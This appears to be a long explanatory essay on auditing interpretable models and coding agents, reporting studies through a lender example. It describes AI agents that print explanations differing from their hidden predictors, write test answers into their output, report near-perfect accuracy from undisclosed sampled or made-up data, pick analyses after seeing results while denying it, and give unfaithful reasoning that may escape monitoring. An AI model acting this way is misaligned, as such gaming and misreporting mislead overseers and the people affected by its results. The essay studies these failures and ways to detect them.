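$$\hat y_1 = b + \sum_j g_j(x_j), \qquad g_j(x) = w_j x + \sum_{k=1}^{2}\left[u_{jk}\,(x - t_{jk})_+ + v_{jk}\,(t_{jk} - x)_+\right]$$

$g_j$ is the bent line for feature $j$, and $t_{jk}$ is one of its bend points. The expression $(z)_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the weights $u_{jk}$ and $v_{jk}$ set how much the slope changes at the bend. If the errors from this stage contain enough predictable variation, an explainable boosting machine is trained to predict them. The final prediction is the sum of the two stages.

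The printed text leaves out the second stage and replaces each bent line in the first with a straight one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the printed equation is exact only above the highest bend.

They illustrate this with 300 rows of artificial data in which $y = 2x_0 + 0.5x_1 + f(x_2)$ plus some noise. The slope of $f$ is 1.5 when $x_2$ is positive and 0.3 when it is negative. HingeEBM printed

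$$y = 1.9688x_0 + 0.5194x_1 + 1.5351x_2 - 0.1190$$

SmartAdditive, fitted to the same data, printed a table of steps for $x_2$ instead of a single slope. With $x_0$ and $x_1$ at zero, a reader would work out these values:

| $x_2$ | True value | From HingeEBM's text | From SmartAdditive's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.72 | 3.34 |
| −2 | −0.60 | −3.19 | −0.38 |

HingeEBM's equation is very accurate for the positive value but off by about 2.6 for the negative one. The function $f(x_2)$ equals $0.3x_2 + 1.2\max(0, x_2)$, but the printing function adds the 1.2 to the 0.3 and applies the resulting slope of 1.5 everywhere, even where $x_2$ is negative and the slope should be 0.3.

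Singh and colleagues write that the hidden second stage captures the bend. If so, HingeEBM predicts about −0.6 at $x_2 = -2$, while its printed equation gives −3.19. Suppose $y$ were a credit score and $x_2$ the money a borrower has left each month, with negative values for a shortfall. An applicant reading the equation would think each further unit of shortfall lowers the score by about 1.5 points, when the model lowers it by about 0.3.

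The heading above the equation, "Ridge Regression", is wrong too. The first stage is a lasso, which penalizes the weights differently, and the second is a set of boosted trees. SmartAdditive prints the same heading, although it also consists of boosted trees.

HingeEBM's printed equation is a post-hoc explanation that looks like the model's own structure. Rudin's objection to surrogate models applies to it, because a reader can't tell from the equation which of the model's predictions it gets wrong.

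Other designs, like HingeEBM, predict with something they don't print. Among the ten designs that Singh and colleagues highlight, at least four of the five most accurate do this. TeacherStudentRuleSpline, for example, predicts with boosted trees and prints a short formula fitted to imitate them. The descriptions of the five less accurate designs mention no hidden predictor, and those designs rank between 0.48 and 0.62. Some still improve on the readable methods that people designed, but none comes close to TabPFN.

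The scoring encourages this split because accuracy depends only on the function that predicts and readability depends largely on the function that prints, so an agent can improve one without changing the other. The two scores also come from different data. Many of the reading tests use straight-line functions, for which a hidden second stage has little to correct and the printed equation is nearly right. The hidden stage may matter much more on the 65 real tables.

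Before relying on such a model, the lender could measure the gap between the printed equation and the model's predictions. It would apply both to the records of a few thousand past borrowers and look at the typical difference and the largest one. If the equation and the model always agree, the equation can go into a refusal letter.

### Designs that recited the answers

The prompt also told the agents not to write the answers to the reading tests into the printed text, but some designs contained them anyway. These designs did well on the 43 tests the agents could see and much worse on the 157 held-out tests, and Singh and colleagues often found the answers when they read the printed text. This was most common when Codex ran at its highest effort setting. For the remaining designs, scores on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.65.

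The scores also depend on which language model reads the text. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 on the 43 visible tests, HingeEBM passed 50%, and both TabPFN and the ordinary explainable boosting machine fell to about zero. When the text lacked the necessary information, GPT-5.4 often declined to answer, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was occasionally right.

An explainable boosting machine can score near zero on these tests even though a person can read its curves from a plot. The language model being tested gets no plot, only a printed description that grows with the data. The tests therefore measure whether a language model can use that text. Singh and colleagues leave testing whether people can use it to future studies.

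The new designs seem to help agents analyse data. Singh and colleagues gave ten of them to four coding agents working on 13 research questions, each with a reference analysis by experts. GPT-4o graded the results, and the average score rose by 8% for the strongest agent and 73% for the weakest. Pointing the agents to established packages of interpretable models made little difference. In mortgage application data, HingeEBM's printed coefficients drew attention to a small effect of gender.

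The grader compared each analysis with the experts' analysis of the same data, not with the fitted model's predictions. A simplified equation can usefully summarize how borrowers differ and still be the wrong basis for explaining why one loan was refused.

### When a language model describes a network

Language models also write post-hoc reports on neural networks. In automated interpretability, one language model reads passages that activate a feature inside a network and writes a description of the feature, such as "mentions of debt". A second model uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the feature's interpretability score measures how well it predicts. Researchers use these scores to compare the sparse autoencoders that extract the features.

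*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, measured how much the scores depend on choices unrelated to the autoencoder. It varied the collection of text, the random draw of example passages, the language model that writes the description, and the description's wording. It then compared these effects with that of changing the autoencoder's design.

For one common score on a small network, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. The design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score. That maximum was on a larger network, where the choice of text collection accounted for 50%.

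The paper measures consistency with the intraclass correlation:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same feature's score when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means that some features reliably score higher than others. For the same score and network, rewording the descriptions gave 0.86, but drawing new passages gave −0.02, so a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next.

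This problem doesn't show up in averages, which stay fairly steady even as individual features change rank. With about 250 features, two top-ten lists chosen at random would share 0.4 features on average. For three of the four scores in the study, top-ten lists from two different draws overlapped about that little. Someone who inspects only the ten "most interpretable" features may therefore be seeing an almost arbitrary selection.

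Some variation is legitimate, since a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on an encyclopedia. But the scores were also unstable between two similar collections of web pages. The study tested the consistency of the scores on only two networks, and it did not test whether they capture what a person would understand.

The reading tests of Singh and colleagues gave more consistent results. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 and 0.85 with those of two other language models, and repeating the tests changed them very little. The questions in those tests are about specific facts of a fitted model or a known function, so the grader has less to decide.

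### What AI-written papers left out

A coding agent's written summary describes the finished model, the data the agent used, what it tried and how it chose. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) compared such accounts with what two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, had actually done. These systems plan an experiment, write and run the code, and then write a paper about it.

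The task was to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented it so that the language models could not have seen it in training. They also flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data.

In 20 runs each, neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In these runs it had used a sample of the supplied data, or new data it had generated itself, and it did not always say so in the final papers. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and made up data in another, and did not disclose this in either paper. According to its logs, it did this to make training or prototyping faster. At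 the lender, the equivalent would be an agent reporting perfect default predictions after testing its model on borrower data it had made up.

Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. They reversed the test scores in sets of five finished experiments, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the change, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. If a system uses test scores to choose an experiment, the test score it then reports is not an independent check on the result.

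A reader of the finished paper has little chance of noticing flaws in the work. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for four kinds of flaw, with 200 projects for each kind, half of them flawed. The model judged each project first from the paper alone, then from the paper, trace logs and code.

| Auditor's result | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
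| Flawed projects detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code helped most with data leakage, raising accuracy from 45.5% to 80%. However, Luo and colleagues had to plant some of the flaws by hand, including data leakage, and they edited the logs to match. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a flaw that doesn't appear in the logs would be harder to find. Because the auditor received the logs and code together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

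An accuracy of 74% is also less useful when most projects are sound. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, the auditor would flag 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of its warnings would be correct. The lender could use such an auditor to decide which projects a person should check, but not to approve or reject them.

The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a model much less capable than those of late 2026. Newer agents may leave out less, or leave out different things.

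### Replaying an agent to test its account

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked newer agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". A properly run test of a question chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result for 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88% and GPT-6-Luna for 98%.

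The agents calculated correctly. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new datasets, between 4.1% and 5.9% gave significant results, as they should. The agents' mistake was looking at the data before choosing what to test. Some tried to correct for this by counting the tests they had run, but that didn't work because the set of tests they counted also depended on the data.

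A human analyst can't forget a dataset and start again, but one can reset an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it on random parts of the data and sort those parts into two groups. In one group, the agent's original analysis looks at least as significant as it first did, and in the other it looks less so. If the agent picks that analysis more often in the first group, its choice depends on the result. They measure this with

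$$\lambda = \frac{a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the shares of reruns in the two groups that pick the original analysis, and $p$ is the reported p-value. A $\lambda$ of 1 means the result made no difference.

In one example, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare. After the first of six regressions, it noted in its log that it would run the others only for breadth, and that this was "not a result-driven decision". It then reported the outcome that had, in its words, "the clearest negative estimate". In the reruns it picked the same analysis 79 times out of 500 when the result looked favourable and 32 times out of 500 when it did not. With a p-value of 0.0123, this gives

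$$\lambda = \frac{0.158}{0.0123 \times 0.158 + 0.9877 \times 0.064} \approx 2.42$$

Multiplying the p-value by $\lambda$ corrects it to about 0.03, so the finding was weaker than reported but still significant.

The agent's denial may have been accurate for that step, but the later choice did depend on the results. The log contained both the denial and the evidence against it, so someone who searched it only for the agent's statements about its motives could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

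Agents differ in this, so the lender would have to test the one it uses. On data about the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. The lender could rerun its agent on random samples of its loans and see whether it drops time in the job only when that improves the score. Each test would take hundreds of runs, though, and would show that the score influenced the choice but not how it did so.

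*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) instructed two coding agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the one whose result was closest to a given hypothesis. Over 20 runs each, the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, which could easily be chance. But the first agent's verdicts shifted towards the hypothesis, and in one run it loosened its threshold to count a result with a p-value of 0.10. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have been misled more than one who looked at the estimates.

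These results may not last. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents with pro- or anti-immigration personas produced findings that matched those views. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did so, but two newer models did not. Gunsilius and colleagues also cite a study that found that most findings about language models weaken or disappear within 15 months of publication.

### Whether a language model knows why it answered

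A coding agent can often explain the loan model it built quite well, because it can read and run the code. It is harder for the agent to explain its own choices. If the lender asks why it dropped applicants' time in their job as an input, the answer comes from a neural network that may have no record of what caused the decision.

One way to test such an explanation is to change something that affects the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. The lender could give a language model the same application twice, once with a note that a senior colleague expects a refusal. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal and the explanation mentions only income, the explanation has left out the cause. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The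 models then tended to choose (A) for new questions too. They justified the choice with arguments about the content and almost never mentioned the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Tests like these can show that an explanation is incomplete, but they can't show that it is complete, because the answer may have other causes that nobody varied.

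Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with what happens inside its network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had probably learned that explanation from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

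There is also some evidence of real introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and rarely reported one when none had been inserted. This suggests the model had some access to its own internal state, though far too little for the lender to depend on. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in all of these studies.

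The lender can still test the agent's reason, as it could an analyst's, for example by putting the column back and retraining the model. That would show whether the reason is a good one, but not whether the agent removed the column for that reason.

Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, citing the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to stronger base models and finds that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The lender's agent would still leave code, commands and outputs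 behind, and the lender could still replay its work.
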